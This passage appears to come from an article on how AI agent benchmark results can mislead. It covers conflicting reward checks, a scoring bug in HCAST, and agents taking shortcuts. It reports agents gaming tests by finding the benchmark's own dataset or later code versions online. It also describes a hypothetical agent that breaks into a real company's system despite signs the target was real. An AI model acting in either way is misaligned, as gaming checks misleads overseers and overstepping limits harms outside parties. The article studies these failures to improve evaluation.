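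They also found contradictory rewards in some tasks where the designers had overlooked a legitimate way to help the customer. A check written in ordinary language accepted this alternative, but the database check rejected it because any change to the records counted as a failure. An engineer who saw only the combined score would record a failure and might train the agent to avoid a good solution.

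Such cases were rare among those Cao and colleagues read. Since they started from successes that the judge had flagged, their review gives little evidence of how often the same faults made agents fail.

### When the test set-up is wrong

Errors in the surrounding software can also move scores in either direction. In one example that Kirgis and colleagues collected, a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for testing AI agents, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In others, the test set-up let agents take shortcuts. Some web-browsing agents found the benchmark's own dataset online, and some coding agents looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. These shortcuts were visible in the logs, but the outcome checks could not distinguish them from real solutions.

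A fault in the set-up doesn't necessarily excuse the agent. Suppose the instructions for a security test tell an agent that its targets are simulated, but a configuration error connects it to the internet and it breaks into a real company's system. The set-up was wrong, but if the agent saw signs that the system was real and carried on anyway, its conduct was wrong too. A single label for the cause would hide one of the two problems. Disconnecting the test from the internet would prevent another break-in but not change how the agent responds to signs that a target is real.
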